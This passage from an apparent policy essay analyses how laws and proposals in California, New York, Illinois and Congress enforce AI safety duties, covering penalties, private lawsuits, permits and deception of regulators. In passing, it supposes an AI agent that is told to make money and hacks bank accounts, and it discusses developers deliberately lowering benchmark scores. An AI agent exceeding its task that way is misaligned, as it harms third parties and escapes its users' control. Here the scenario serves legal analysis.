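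Illinois's governor signed a third law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The Legal Examiner describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of AI developers. Audits should help the attorney general, who will not have to rely entirely on what a developer chooses to disclose.

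The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, though many parts of the Illinois law don't start until 2028. Neither state can have an enforcement record yet, and California's law has applied for less than a year.

None of these laws penalizes a developer simply for causing harm. A developer could owe a penalty for hiding a serious incident even if nobody died. In the hospital case, a developer that had published an adequate framework, followed it and reported the attack on time would owe no penalty for the sixty deaths.

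### What a $1 million penalty can change

The earlier deterrence example involved a $200 million precaution that reduced expected harm by $250 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a developer that cared only about penalties would need to expect 200 violations at the maximum before it paid for the precaution. It would need to expect 68 in New York, or eight under the version of the bill that New York's legislature first passed.

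The comparison is somewhat unfair because these laws mostly require cheaper measures. If a safety report costs $300,000 to prepare, a likely penalty of $1 million is reason enough to publish it.

The penalty is too small to deter a developer from hiding an incident when reporting it would add much more to the developer's expected damages. In the same example, a damning test report raised expected damages from $250 million to $500 million. If reporting an incident had the same effect, a developer that hid it would save $250 million in expected damages and risk a $1 million penalty. It might worry more that the truth would come out in a victim's lawsuit and lead a jury to award punitive damages. Ordinary tort law would then encourage honest reporting more than the statute does.

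The duty to follow a framework has a weakness too, because the developer writes the framework. The statutes list topics that it must cover but let developers set many of their own limits. A developer that promises to withhold any model that can disable a hospital's computers violates that duty if it releases one. But if the developer promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards", an attorney general may have little to enforce.

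The size of the penalty also depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose a developer releases a model in breach of its framework and leaves it online for 300 days. The developer would call this one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million in California, but the attorney general might count 300, one for each day. The penalty section does not specify how to count, so a legislature that wanted larger penalties for continuing violations should say so.

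### The argument against private enforcement

Opponents of private rights of action say that lawyers looking for fees make poor regulators. Goldberg and Hansen made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, an October 2025 paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Both work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies.

They accept that people injured by AI should be able to sue for their losses, but they object to laws that let private lawyers collect a fixed sum for each violation, whether or not it hurt anyone. A lawyer who finds a small mistake that a company has repeated thousands of times can bring a class action, a single suit on behalf of everyone affected, and claim the fixed sum for each repetition. A company facing a claim that large may settle even if it would probably win.

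Their main example is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to tell people before collecting their fingerprints or scanning their faces. The act lets an "aggrieved" person claim $1,000 per violation. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that people could be aggrieved without suffering any harm. Illinois had nine cases under the act in the year before the ruling, 134 in the year after, and more than 200 in the next. In one of them, the restaurant chain White Castle faced potential liability of $17 billion because 9,500 employees had allegedly scanned their fingerprints at work without proper notice.

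A federal law lets people claim up to $1,500 for each unwanted call or text message, and plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67 percent more than the year before. Under the federal law on disability access, one self-described "tester" filed more than 600 suits in five years against hotels over their websites, though she did not intend to stay at any of them.

Goldberg and Hansen argue that public officials investigate before they sue and can give an honest company time to correct a mistake. California's attorney general reported in 2021 that companies complied in 75 percent of the cases where his office sent a notice under the state's privacy law.

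### How far the argument applies to catastrophes

These figures do not show how many of the lawsuits lacked merit. The jump in Illinois after 2019 would be expected if the ruling encouraged trivial claims, but also if many employers had been breaking the law and their workers had previously been unable to do anything about it. The private right to sue over unwanted calls dates from 1991, so it cannot by itself explain a sudden rise in 2024.

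Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study by Chamber of Progress, a trade group that technology companies fund. The study found that plaintiffs in the Illinois cases received an average of $506 while their lawyers received $11.5 million. This compares one person's share with the fee for representing a whole class. If the lawyers took a third of a settlement, for example, the class would have received $23 million, enough to pay $506 each to about 45,000 people. The lawyers may still have earned too much, but the two averages don't show whether they did.

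White Castle's $17 billion came from multiplying a fixed sum by the number of scans. In 2024 the Illinois legislature fixed most of this problem by letting each person recover only once, without ending the private right of action. At $1,000 each, 9,500 employees could claim $9.5 million, less than a thousandth of the earlier total.

Suits over an AI catastrophe would also differ from these examples. The hospital families have suffered real losses and would be seeking compensation for them. Goldberg and Hansen's argument gives no reason to keep such people out of court. A high damage threshold, such as a hundred deaths, leaves even less room for trivial claims, because the technical mistakes that lawyers find by searching websites would not meet it. Once a legislature has adopted such a threshold, barring victims from suing would do little more to prevent frivolous suits.

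Their argument is stronger for laws such as SB 53. If any lawyer could collect $1 million for each misleading sentence in a safety framework, many would read the frameworks closely. Developers would respond by writing shorter, vaguer ones, and the public would learn less about the risks. This is a good reason to let only officials collect penalties for violations that have not injured anyone.

Goldberg and Hansen go further and oppose even government penalties for the use of AI unless someone used it maliciously and caused specific harm. They are discussing matters such as discrimination in insurance contracts. Applied to frontier developers, such a rule would let them hide a dangerous test result without penalty as long as nobody had been hurt yet.

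### When officials do not sue

If only one official can enforce a law, that official can leave it unenforced. Texas passed a biometric privacy law in 2009 that only its attorney general could enforce, and the office brought its first case under it in 2022, against Meta. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion. In Illinois, users first sued the company, then called Facebook, over biometric privacy in 2015. It settled for $650 million. About 15 percent went to the lawyers, and more than a million users received several hundred dollars each.

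Texas obtained more money, but it sued seven years later. For thirteen years the state brought no case, and companies had little reason to fear the law. A statute with large penalties can therefore go unenforced for a long time. Two cases cannot prove that private enforcement works better, though, and Texas's delay may have had causes that would not apply to an AI disaster.

Cost could keep an attorney general from suing a frontier AI developer. The office would need experts who can examine a model, and many of the people who know most about these models work for or with developers. If the case concerned a single violation with a penalty capped at $1 million, the state could easily spend more than it would win. An attorney general can bring a case that loses money, but doing so leaves less for other cases.

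Politics can also influence whether a government sues. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are elected, so they may hesitate to sue a company that employs many of their voters, or be too eager to sue an unpopular one before an election. Goldberg and Hansen concede that some attorneys general have brought questionable cases.

Federal officials have mixed motives as well. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September, then signed a safety accord with leading AI executives on September 29. That month the Justice Department also backed OpenAI in its copyright dispute with *The New York Times*. The department might still sue OpenAI after a disaster, but if nobody else could, victims would depend on officials with reasons to stay on good terms with the company.

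The Trump administration says it prefers legal liability to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the president wants the Justice Department to step in if models get out of hand. On October 9 his new AI task force warned developers to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences. But officials still need a law to enforce. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acted on its own.

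Victims also receive nothing from a civil penalty unless the legislature provides for it. If California's attorney general won the maximum penalty for ten violations in the hospital case, the state would receive $10 million. If the state divided all of it among the families, each would get about $167,000. For many, that would not replace even a few years of lost income, so the families would still need to bring their own claims.

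### Three proposals that let victims sue

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act allows both private and government suits. People who suffer catastrophic harm can sue alone or as a class. A state attorney general can seek court orders and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, or penalties with no limit if the harm is a disruption of critical infrastructure. After the hospital attack, the state could therefore seek a penalty as large as the cost of the $200 million precaution, in addition to whatever the families won.

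The wording of this section needs work because it allows people to sue over a "violation" of the bill's strict liability rule, but that rule only makes developers pay for harm and does not forbid anything. A court would probably let victims sue anyway, since that is the purpose of the bill. It would have more trouble deciding what penalty, if any, a developer owed the state after taking every precaution, because that developer would have broken no rule.

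The bill also leaves room for some weak suits, despite its high thresholds for deaths and property damage, because it covers any "significant disruption" of critical infrastructure. A lawyer could allege that somebody's AI agent caused a long power cut and demand a settlement. Requiring a minimum number of people affected, or of hours without service, would make such claims easier to dismiss.

The AI LEAD Act would let a longer list of plaintiffs sue in federal court. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary of the bill, lists the U.S. Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals.

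The choice of federal court matters because the Constitution allows private people to sue there only over a concrete injury. Goldberg and Hansen quote the Supreme Court's example from *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which a woman can sue a reckless driver who hits her car, but not if he only swerves near her and she gets home safely. State courts do not have to follow this rule. By sending suits to federal court, the AI LEAD Act would block many claims without injury while still letting victims sue. It would not block every minor claim, since two federal appeals courts have held that a single unwanted call or text is injury enough.

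A proposed federal bill would give victims four years to sue, with extra protection for minors, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. It would also cover harm that happened before it became law, if the victim sued afterwards. The law firm warns that this raises questions of fairness and due process. Covering past harm could help families who have no other remedy, but it cannot make a developer more careful about a model it has already released.

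Senator Durbin argues in Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that "allowing victims to sue" will force developers to keep safety in mind when they build their products. The bill's supporters include several groups for parents and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. Lawyers who sue companies have an interest in private rights of action, just as lawyers who defend companies have an interest in opposing them.

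The third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, focuses on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on their own. Trahan released it as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. A discussion draft invites comments before a member of Congress introduces a bill.

Wu reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* adds that they could sue developers for damages. According to Stanciuc, the draft would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. It therefore combines private enforcement with strict liability.

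In the earlier example, a user tells a model to make money and does not expect it to hack into bank accounts. The account holders are third parties, and they may recover nothing under negligence law if both the user and the developer were careful. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that current law might hold nobody liable even when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Under Trahan's approach, the account holders could recover from the developer without proving that its tests or safeguards were inadequate, but they would still have to prove that the agent took their money.

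A rule like this could help prevent catastrophes even if most of the cases were small. A developer that had to pay for every theft by its agents would learn how they misbehave long before one caused a disaster. Courts would also gain experience with these cases. The drawback would be many more lawsuits, including some from people who wrongly blamed an agent for their losses. Reliable records of what each agent did would let courts dismiss those claims quickly.

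The hospital case would be harder for this approach, as it is for the ARCH Act, because a criminal ordered the attack. Congress would need to decide whether developers should pay for harm that a user ordered, and whether the rule should cover harm of any size.

Trahan also supports government enforcement. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits, with civil penalties and court orders for those that don't comply. The two drafts could work together, with officials enforcing the safety plans and victims suing over their injuries.

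| Law or proposal | Who may enforce it | Must someone have been hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | The state attorney general | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | The state attorney general | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | The state attorney general | No |
| ARCH Act | Victims, classes of victims and the state attorney general | Yes, for victims |
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, classes, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General | Yes |
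| CLAIM Act draft | Third parties harmed by AI agents | Yes |

### Attorneys general against OpenAI

Attorneys general do not always need a new AI law to sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policy.

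These suits are evidence against the claim that officials will not confront a powerful AI company. Nine states have sued without waiting for a catastrophe or for Congress to act. Attorneys general have long sued companies for misleading consumers about the safety of their products, and these allegations fit that role.

Private plaintiffs, however, sued AI companies before Florida did. A federal judge let Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google go ahead in 2025, and Florida sued OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. Such suits can uncover documents and identify injured people, which helps officials decide whether a wider case is worthwhile. If only governments could sue over any AI harm, officials would have lost this source of information and the families would have lost their chance of compensation.

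The states can also ask for things that matter more to the public than to any one victim. Lau and colleagues report that Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A grieving family would usually have less reason to insist on this, because a settlement would compensate them whether or not the next model was safe. Such an order could affect OpenAI's decisions far more than a $1 million penalty, unless Congress preempted state suits like this one.

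The attorneys general's complaints are still limited evidence of how governments would handle a catastrophe. They concern harm to individual users, who can describe what a chatbot told them, whereas the hospital patients never used the attacker's model. States that readily protect children from a well-known product also might not spend years investigating a technical failure that voters had barely heard of.

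### A suit to halt development

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, asking for an order blocking further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

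The suit comes before any catastrophe, so it resembles the cases without injury that worry Goldberg and Hansen. However, the plaintiffs want the companies to stop, and California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs obtain court orders and the return of their money, but not damages. Their lawyers have no fixed sum to multiply by a large number of violations, so a theory about lawyers who sue for quick settlements does not explain this case well.

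Private plaintiffs must first show that they have the right to sue. In the 1990s, California lawyers used the state's consumer protection laws against car dealers that wrote "APR" instead of "Annual Percentage Rate" and nail salons that used the same bottle of polish for several customers. Voters responded in 2004 with Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to show an injury and a loss of money or property, so they cannot sue under those laws merely because they fear what future models might do.

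Nonprofits may be able to meet this requirement. In 2023, the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* that an organisation can do so if it spent staff time and money responding to a practice that threatened its mission. A group that diverted staff to deal with dangerous AI development could make a similar argument, but it would also have to show that its spending went beyond preparing the lawsuit.

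If the case gets past that stage, the judge would have to weigh the possible deaths of people all over the world against the benefits of future models, and then supervise an order against five of the largest AI developers while their foreign rivals kept working. Courts are badly placed to make that choice, because they ordinarily decide whether one company wronged one group of people. Elected legislators have more authority to make it. Florida's request is easier for a court to handle, because it concerns one company and sets a condition for further work.

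The best argument for allowing lawsuits before an injury occurs is that compensation may come too late. Weil's "practically non-compensable" harms include disasters after which no court could make the developer pay. If the law requires an injury first, nobody can sue over those harms while a suit would still be useful. This supports giving someone, such as an attorney general or a permit agency, the power to act early, but it does not show that every advocacy group should have that power.

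The suit could also discourage company leaders from warning the public if courts treat such warnings as evidence against the people who give them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in a September essay, and Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI then joined Anthropic in pledging to slow development. Both companies are defendants. A court could reduce this problem by relying more on a company's test results and release decisions than on its leaders' speeches.

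California's unfair competition law may also let private plaintiffs get around government-only enforcement. People who have suffered the required loss can use it to challenge unlawful business practices, and the penalty section of SB 53 reserves only the civil penalty for the attorney general. A plaintiff might therefore seek a court order forcing a developer to obey SB 53. A court might refuse because it believes the legislature meant to leave all enforcement to the attorney general. New York's text avoids much of this uncertainty by stating that it creates no private right of action. Goldberg and Hansen recommend such a statement because courts sometimes infer a private right when a law doesn't mention one.

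### Filters for private suits

A legislature has options between letting only one official sue and letting anyone sue. The simplest is to require plaintiffs to show an actual injury, as Congress did for securities class actions in 1995. Goldberg and Hansen say that this reform largely worked. Under such a rule, the hospital families could sue because they could prove their losses, but no private party could sue over a missing safety report that had not yet hurt anyone.

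Another approach gives officials the first chance to act. Under the Clean Water Act, a private group that wants to sue a polluter must usually give the government and the polluter 60 days' notice. If the government is already pursuing the case diligently in court, the group cannot bring its own. Any penalty goes to the U.S. Treasury. A similar rule for frontier AI could let a private group sue a developer for failing to publish a safety framework if the attorney general did nothing for 60 days. In an emergency, the waiting period would have to be shorter.

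A stricter version would require an official to approve each private suit. This would stop most frivolous cases, but it would also let a captured or overworked official block good ones, which is the problem private suits are supposed to solve. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the federal government, instead lets a private person file the case in secret, and the government then decides whether to take it over. If it declines, the private person can usually continue. The government can ask the court to dismiss a case, but the person who brought it has a chance to be heard. An AI liability law could require an official who wanted to stop a suit to give a judge written reasons.

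Legislatures can also change who pays the lawyers. In the United States, each side normally pays its own. Suppose a family has a $5 million claim against a developer. Pursuing it would cost the family $1 million, and defending against it would cost the developer $3 million. The table shows how high the family's chance of winning must be for suing to make financial sense.

| Rule on legal costs | Minimum chance of winning |
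|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | 20 percent |
| The developer pays the family's costs if the family wins | About 17 percent |
| The loser pays both sides' costs | About 44 percent |

Making the loser pay the winner's legal costs would discourage weak suits, but it would also stop a family with a 40 percent chance of winning. Such a claim is far from frivolous, and even good claims may have uncertain prospects in the first cases about a new technology. Few families could risk an extra $3 million, whatever their chances.

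Paying only successful plaintiffs' costs has the opposite problem, because people can still have an incentive to sue even when they can't win damages. Under the federal disability access law, private plaintiffs cannot get damages, but if they win, the defendant may have to pay their lawyers. The woman who sued more than 600 hotels used that law.

Employment discrimination cases use a more careful rule. Winning plaintiffs can usually recover their costs, but winning defendants can recover theirs only if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable or without foundation. In AI cases, this rule would leave a family with a serious but uncertain claim free to sue, while a lawyer who blamed a developer for a power cut without any evidence might have to pay the developer's $3 million in costs.

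In 2024, Vermont's legislature passed a privacy bill that would have allowed private suits only from 2027 to 2029, and only against data brokers and companies that processed the data of at least 100,000 residents. The governor vetoed it, partly because he feared it would make the state hostile to business. A trial period makes more sense for frequent violations, such as late incident reports, than for catastrophes, because two years without a disaster would reveal almost nothing about how families would use their right to sue after one.

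## What happens if a developer lies to get a permit or releases without one?

A permit requirement would let the government take enforcement action before any disaster if a developer lies in its application, goes ahead after a refusal, or ignores a condition of its approval.

Suppose the developer in the hospital case had left its hacking result out of a permit application. A prosecutor could compare the application with the test report and show that whoever signed the application had read the report. If the agency had approved the model on condition that the developer check every user's identity, the company's records would show whether it did. The offence would be complete before any attack, so the prosecutor would not have to prove that the attack depended on this model or that a particular patient would otherwise have lived.

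A permit rule would help the families less. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralysed after a chiropractor without a medical licence treated her, and New York's highest court held that the lack of a licence did not by itself show that the treatment was careless. By the same reasoning, the families would have to show that the agency would have refused the model or required a safeguard that would have stopped the attack.

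People harmed by an AI system might not be able to sue over the developer's lie. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients who said that bone screws had injured them accused a consultant of deceiving the Food and Drug Administration to get the screws onto the market. The Supreme Court rejected those claims because federal law leaves it to the agency to police fraud against itself. The Court also worried that applicants who feared such suits would overwhelm the agency with paperwork. Congress could write a different rule for AI.

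### The Center for AI Policy's 2024 act

No American law requires a permit for a frontier model. Two of the most complete proposals to require one are bills that the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, drafted for Congress in 2024 and 2025. The group has since run out of money and stopped most of its work.

The Center's announcement of the first, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists civil and criminal liability among the act's main provisions but does not state the penalties. The details here come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2024), a blog post that summarizes the act clause by clause.

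The act would have created a federal agency to sort AI systems by danger. Systems trained with fewer than 10^24 operations would start in the lowest tier, with no restrictions. Above that level, a developer would have to register its training plan and test the system every month. If the system scored 80 percent on any of a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability), the developer would have to stop training and report it. The system would then count as "high-concern" and need permits.

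The four permits would cover hardware, training, possession of the model's weights, and deployment. A substantial change to the model would require a new one. A panel of three randomly chosen officials would decide within 60 days. They would score factors such as the developer's explanation of why the planned abilities were safe, its plan to halt training if results departed from its predictions, and its ability to shut the system down after release. A developer could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

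The civil liability section combined almost every legal tool available to victims. Developers would owe a duty of care and be strictly liable. Liability would be joint and several, private parties and the government could sue, and courts could award punitive damages. Developers could not defend themselves by pointing out that the model was open source, or that nobody could have foreseen it pursuing aims its makers did not intend. Mowshowitz supports liability in principle but suspects this version went too far.

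The section made an exception for "bona fide error", or honest mistakes, but its scope would depend on how courts read it. If courts counted a danger missed despite careful testing as an honest mistake, the developer would escape liability in the case where strict liability differs most from negligence.

The act's felonies carried 10 to 25 years in prison. A person would commit one by:

- knowingly making a false statement in an application, or fraudulently promising to take safety precautions;
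- training a model after the agency had refused a permit;
- knowingly breaking a condition of a permit;
- ignoring an emergency order despite having the power to comply.

The misdemeanors carried six months to a year of imprisonment, plus fines. They covered using or improving a frontier model without a permit, recklessly failing to meet the act's requirements, knowingly filing an incomplete or misleading application, and deliberately spoiling a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny.

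Mowshowitz was unsure how to separate a false application from a misleading one. For example, a developer might truthfully report that its model failed nine hacking tests but omit a tenth, in which the model shut down a simulated hospital network. That omission would be a misdemeanor. Writing that the model had failed all ten tests would be a felony with a minimum sentence of ten years, even though it would misinform the agency just as much.

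### Why staying silent could be safer than applying

Mowshowitz criticizes the act most sharply for treating developers that never applied for a permit far more gently than developers that applied, were refused and went ahead.

| What the developer does | Offence under the 2024 act | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Applies honestly and trains only with approval | None | None |
| Never applies and trains anyway | Misdemeanor | 6 months to 1 year |
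| Files a knowingly misleading application | Misdemeanor | 6 months to 1 year |
| Lowers a test score to avoid scrutiny | Misdemeanor | 6 months to 1 year |
| Applies, receives a refusal and trains anyway | Felony | 10 to 25 years |
| Knowingly lies in the application | Felony | 10 to 25 years |

Suppose an executive intends to train a model whatever the agency decides, and thinks she has a 50 percent chance of being convicted if she breaks the law. If she never applies for a permit, she risks at most a year in prison, so her expected sentence is at most six months. If she applies honestly and puts the chance of refusal at 40 percent, she has a 20 percent chance of going to prison for at least ten years, so her expected sentence is at least two years. Her expected sentence is shorter if she doesn't apply whenever the chance of refusal is above 10 percent.

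Applying would also tell the agency that the project exists, which would make a conviction more likely. The agency would be most likely to refuse permits for the most dangerous models, so their developers would have the strongest reason not to apply.

Other parts of the law would narrow the gap. If the government discovered the project, it could issue an emergency order, and continuing after that would be a felony. Federal courts can generally fine an offender up to twice its gain from a crime, even a misdemeanor, so the company itself might lose as much by staying silent as by defying a refusal. But these threats work only if somebody finds out about the project, which the act's plan to track high-performance AI chips would have made more likely.

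One reason to punish defiance more heavily is that a company that has been refused a permit knows it is breaking the law, while a small laboratory might not realise that its model had crossed into the permit tier. A better rule would make it a felony to train a model without a permit that the developer knew it needed, whether or not they had applied, and keep the misdemeanor for people who should have known but did not. Jules Robins, a reader whom Mowshowitz quotes, liked the act overall but found some of its punishments light for violations that "could well be pivotal".

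### Lowering a test score on purpose

Under the act, a developer that rigged a benchmark might never have to apply for a permit. If a model's true score was 85 percent and the developer arranged for it to score 75, the model would stay below the 80 percent threshold for needing one. Mowshowitz considers this as bad as lying on an application, or perhaps worse, and thinks it has to be a felony. His view is hard to dispute, because a false application at least brings the model to the attention of officials who might spot the lie.

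Volkswagen similarly deceived a regulator to sell diesel cars in the United States. The cars needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before they could go on sale, and the company installed software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. A court sentenced one of its managers, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years in prison. Prosecutors did not have to identify anyone the fumes had made ill.

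Intent would often be harder to prove for an AI model. A developer that trains a model to refuse hacking requests for safety reasons will also lower its hacking score. Testers may also get a low score because they wrote poor instructions or gave the model too little time. A permit law could reduce this uncertainty by requiring developers to test a version of the model without its safeguards and to describe how they ran the tests. A developer that rigged the result would then usually have to make a false statement about its methods, which is easier to prove than a bad motive.

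### What the 2025 act changed

The Center's second attempt, the Responsible AI Act, was meant to appeal more to Republicans. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, describes it as relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. The bill would cover only the largest general-purpose systems and exempt developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, according to the Center for AI Policy (2025). Before releasing a covered system, a developer would need independent auditors to confirm that its safeguards were adequate. A federal office would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

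The spending floor spares small companies the paperwork, but it also gives developers another figure to misstate. A developer that spent $1.1 billion on training could escape the whole system by booking $150 million of that as general research. The rule would therefore need a clear definition of training costs and a penalty for false accounts.

Outside auditors make some lies harder to tell, because they can rerun a developer's tests. But Green-Lowe complains that developers now often give evaluators early versions of a model, too little access and too little time. Compulsory audits would strengthen the auditors' position, and the federal office could block a release if it thought an audit inadequate. Unless the law provided otherwise, however, the developer would probably still choose and pay the auditor, which would give the auditor a financial reason to be lenient.

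The new act also changed who could sue. The federal government could sue when a model created a major security risk, apparently without waiting for an injury. Private groups could sue only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. The hospital attack caused $900 million of losses, so the families and hospitals would not reach the threshold even if they sued together and every dollar counted as tangible. They would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

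It is less clear what a plaintiff would have to prove. The Center's announcement promises "a standard of care", a term normally used in negligence law, and leaves open whether any strict liability survived from the 2024 text. Liability would remain joint and several, which Green-Lowe says would stop developers from shifting blame to business partners with little money. A developer with a permit could still face damages. Green-Lowe wants companies to keep a financial reason to act on what they know about their own models, since the government will never know all of it.

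The announcement of the 2025 act doesn't mention criminal penalties, although the one for the 2024 act did. If the Center dropped them from the act, a developer that lied would mainly face the loss of its permit, civil suits and any penalties under general criminal law.

The Center's *Model Legislation* (2025) calls its proposal "relatively ambitious" but also roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity. Legislators have mostly taken a different approach. A Senate bill from December 2024, now defunct, would have created a federal review office and banned the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The states that have acted since then require published safety plans, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as an emerging consensus.

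### New York's licensing bill

A licensing bill has been before New York's legislature since October 2023. The current version, the New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025), was still in committee at its latest recorded action in January 2026, according to LegiList's *A 3356*. It will lapse when the two-year session ends in December.

The bill covers far more than frontier models. A "high-risk" system could be one that helps diagnose patients, controls a vehicle, scores borrowers or profiles people for advertising. Its operator would need a licence to run it in New York and would have to apply under oath.

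Anyone who knowingly misstated or left out an important fact would commit a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $500, up to six months in prison, or both. A company cannot go to prison, so it would risk a $500 fine and the loss of its licence. The bill also has a much larger civil penalty, equal to the offender's gain or the damage it caused, but only for violations that have no other penalty in the bill. Since lying already carries the $500 fine, the civil penalty seems not to apply.

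The bill is much harder on operators that never apply. If they knew their system probably needed a licence, the state could impose punitive fines with no stated limit and ban them from getting a licence in future. A company with a dangerous system would therefore do better to apply and lie. New York's perjury law would help correct this, since a false sworn statement meant to mislead an official can be a felony punishable by up to four years in prison.

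The bill's heaviest penalties are for letting code spread beyond anyone's control. An employee who wilfully let this happen could face up to four years in prison. If the code belonged to a financial system, such as one that trades shares, even negligence could bring up to 15 years. It is hard to see why negligence with trading software should carry thirty times the maximum prison term for knowingly lying about a system that runs a city's water supply.

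### Lying to the government is already a crime

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code would already cover lying to a federal AI agency, so Congress would not need to create a new offence. It punishes anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a false statement, or conceals a fact, in a matter before the federal government. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. The falsehood must be "material", meaning capable of influencing an official decision, but it need not have actually influenced one. Concealment and outright falsehood carry the same maximum, unlike in the Center's 2024 act.

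The offence also covers information given voluntarily. On June 2, 2026, the White House set up a framework under which developers can let the government examine certain models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that the framework is officially voluntary but backed by the threat of export controls. The administration reportedly finished it in early August without publishing it (Center for American Progress, 2026). A developer that took part and lied about its test results could be prosecuted under Section 1001, while one that declined would have made no false statement. Apart from the threat of export controls, the framework therefore also gives developers a reason to stay silent.

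Older licensing systems differ in how they treat lying and operating without permission.

| System | Knowingly lying to the regulator | Operating without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Center's 2024 act | 10 to 25 years | Up to 1 year, or 10 to 25 years after a refusal |
| New York bill | Up to 6 months, apart from perjury | Fines and a possible ban |
| Federal drug law | Up to 5 years, and a possible ban from the industry | Up to 1 year, or 3 years with intent to defraud or mislead |
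| Federal nuclear law | Up to 5 years | Up to 10 years if wilful |

Wilfully running a reactor without a licence carries twice the maximum prison term for making a false statement, so nuclear law gives reactor operators a much stronger reason to apply than the Center's 2024 act gave AI developers.

Drug law also bans some offenders from working in the industry, which may worry a scientist more than a fine. After some makers of generic drugs bribed officials and submitted false data in the 1980s, Congress required the Food and Drug Administration to bar people convicted of felonies connected with drug approval from working for companies that seek it. A similar rule for AI would end the career of a manager who falsified a safety test, even if the company paid the manager's fine.

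Penalties in aviation can be small relative to the business they regulate. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to deceive regulators about its flight-control software. Congress also created a civil penalty for manufacturers that knowingly withhold critical safety information, but the maximum is $1 million, and a single airliner costs many times that.

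### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

A nuclear case from Ohio comes closest to what an AI permit agency would face. In August 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that reactors of a common type might have dangerous cracks in the lids of their pressure vessels, and asked operators what inspections they had done. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to avoid an early shutdown. In its replies, it gave the impression that past inspections had been thorough, even though boric acid deposits had hidden part of the lid.

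The commission let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The lining held, and nobody was hurt.

In 2006 the company admitted that its employees had knowingly misled the commission, and it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted two engineers of deceiving the commission and acquitted a contractor. Both engineers received probation rather than prison, one with four months of home confinement and the other with a fine.

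A tort suit would have failed because no one was injured, so the case supports the main argument for permits. Its value as a deterrent is more doubtful. The false statements kept the plant open for months, as the company wanted. The commission learned of the corrosion only when workers repaired the lid, and an AI model may never get an equivalent inspection. Prosecutors brought engineers to trial, although senior managers had more to gain from keeping the plant running.

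### Orders instead of permits

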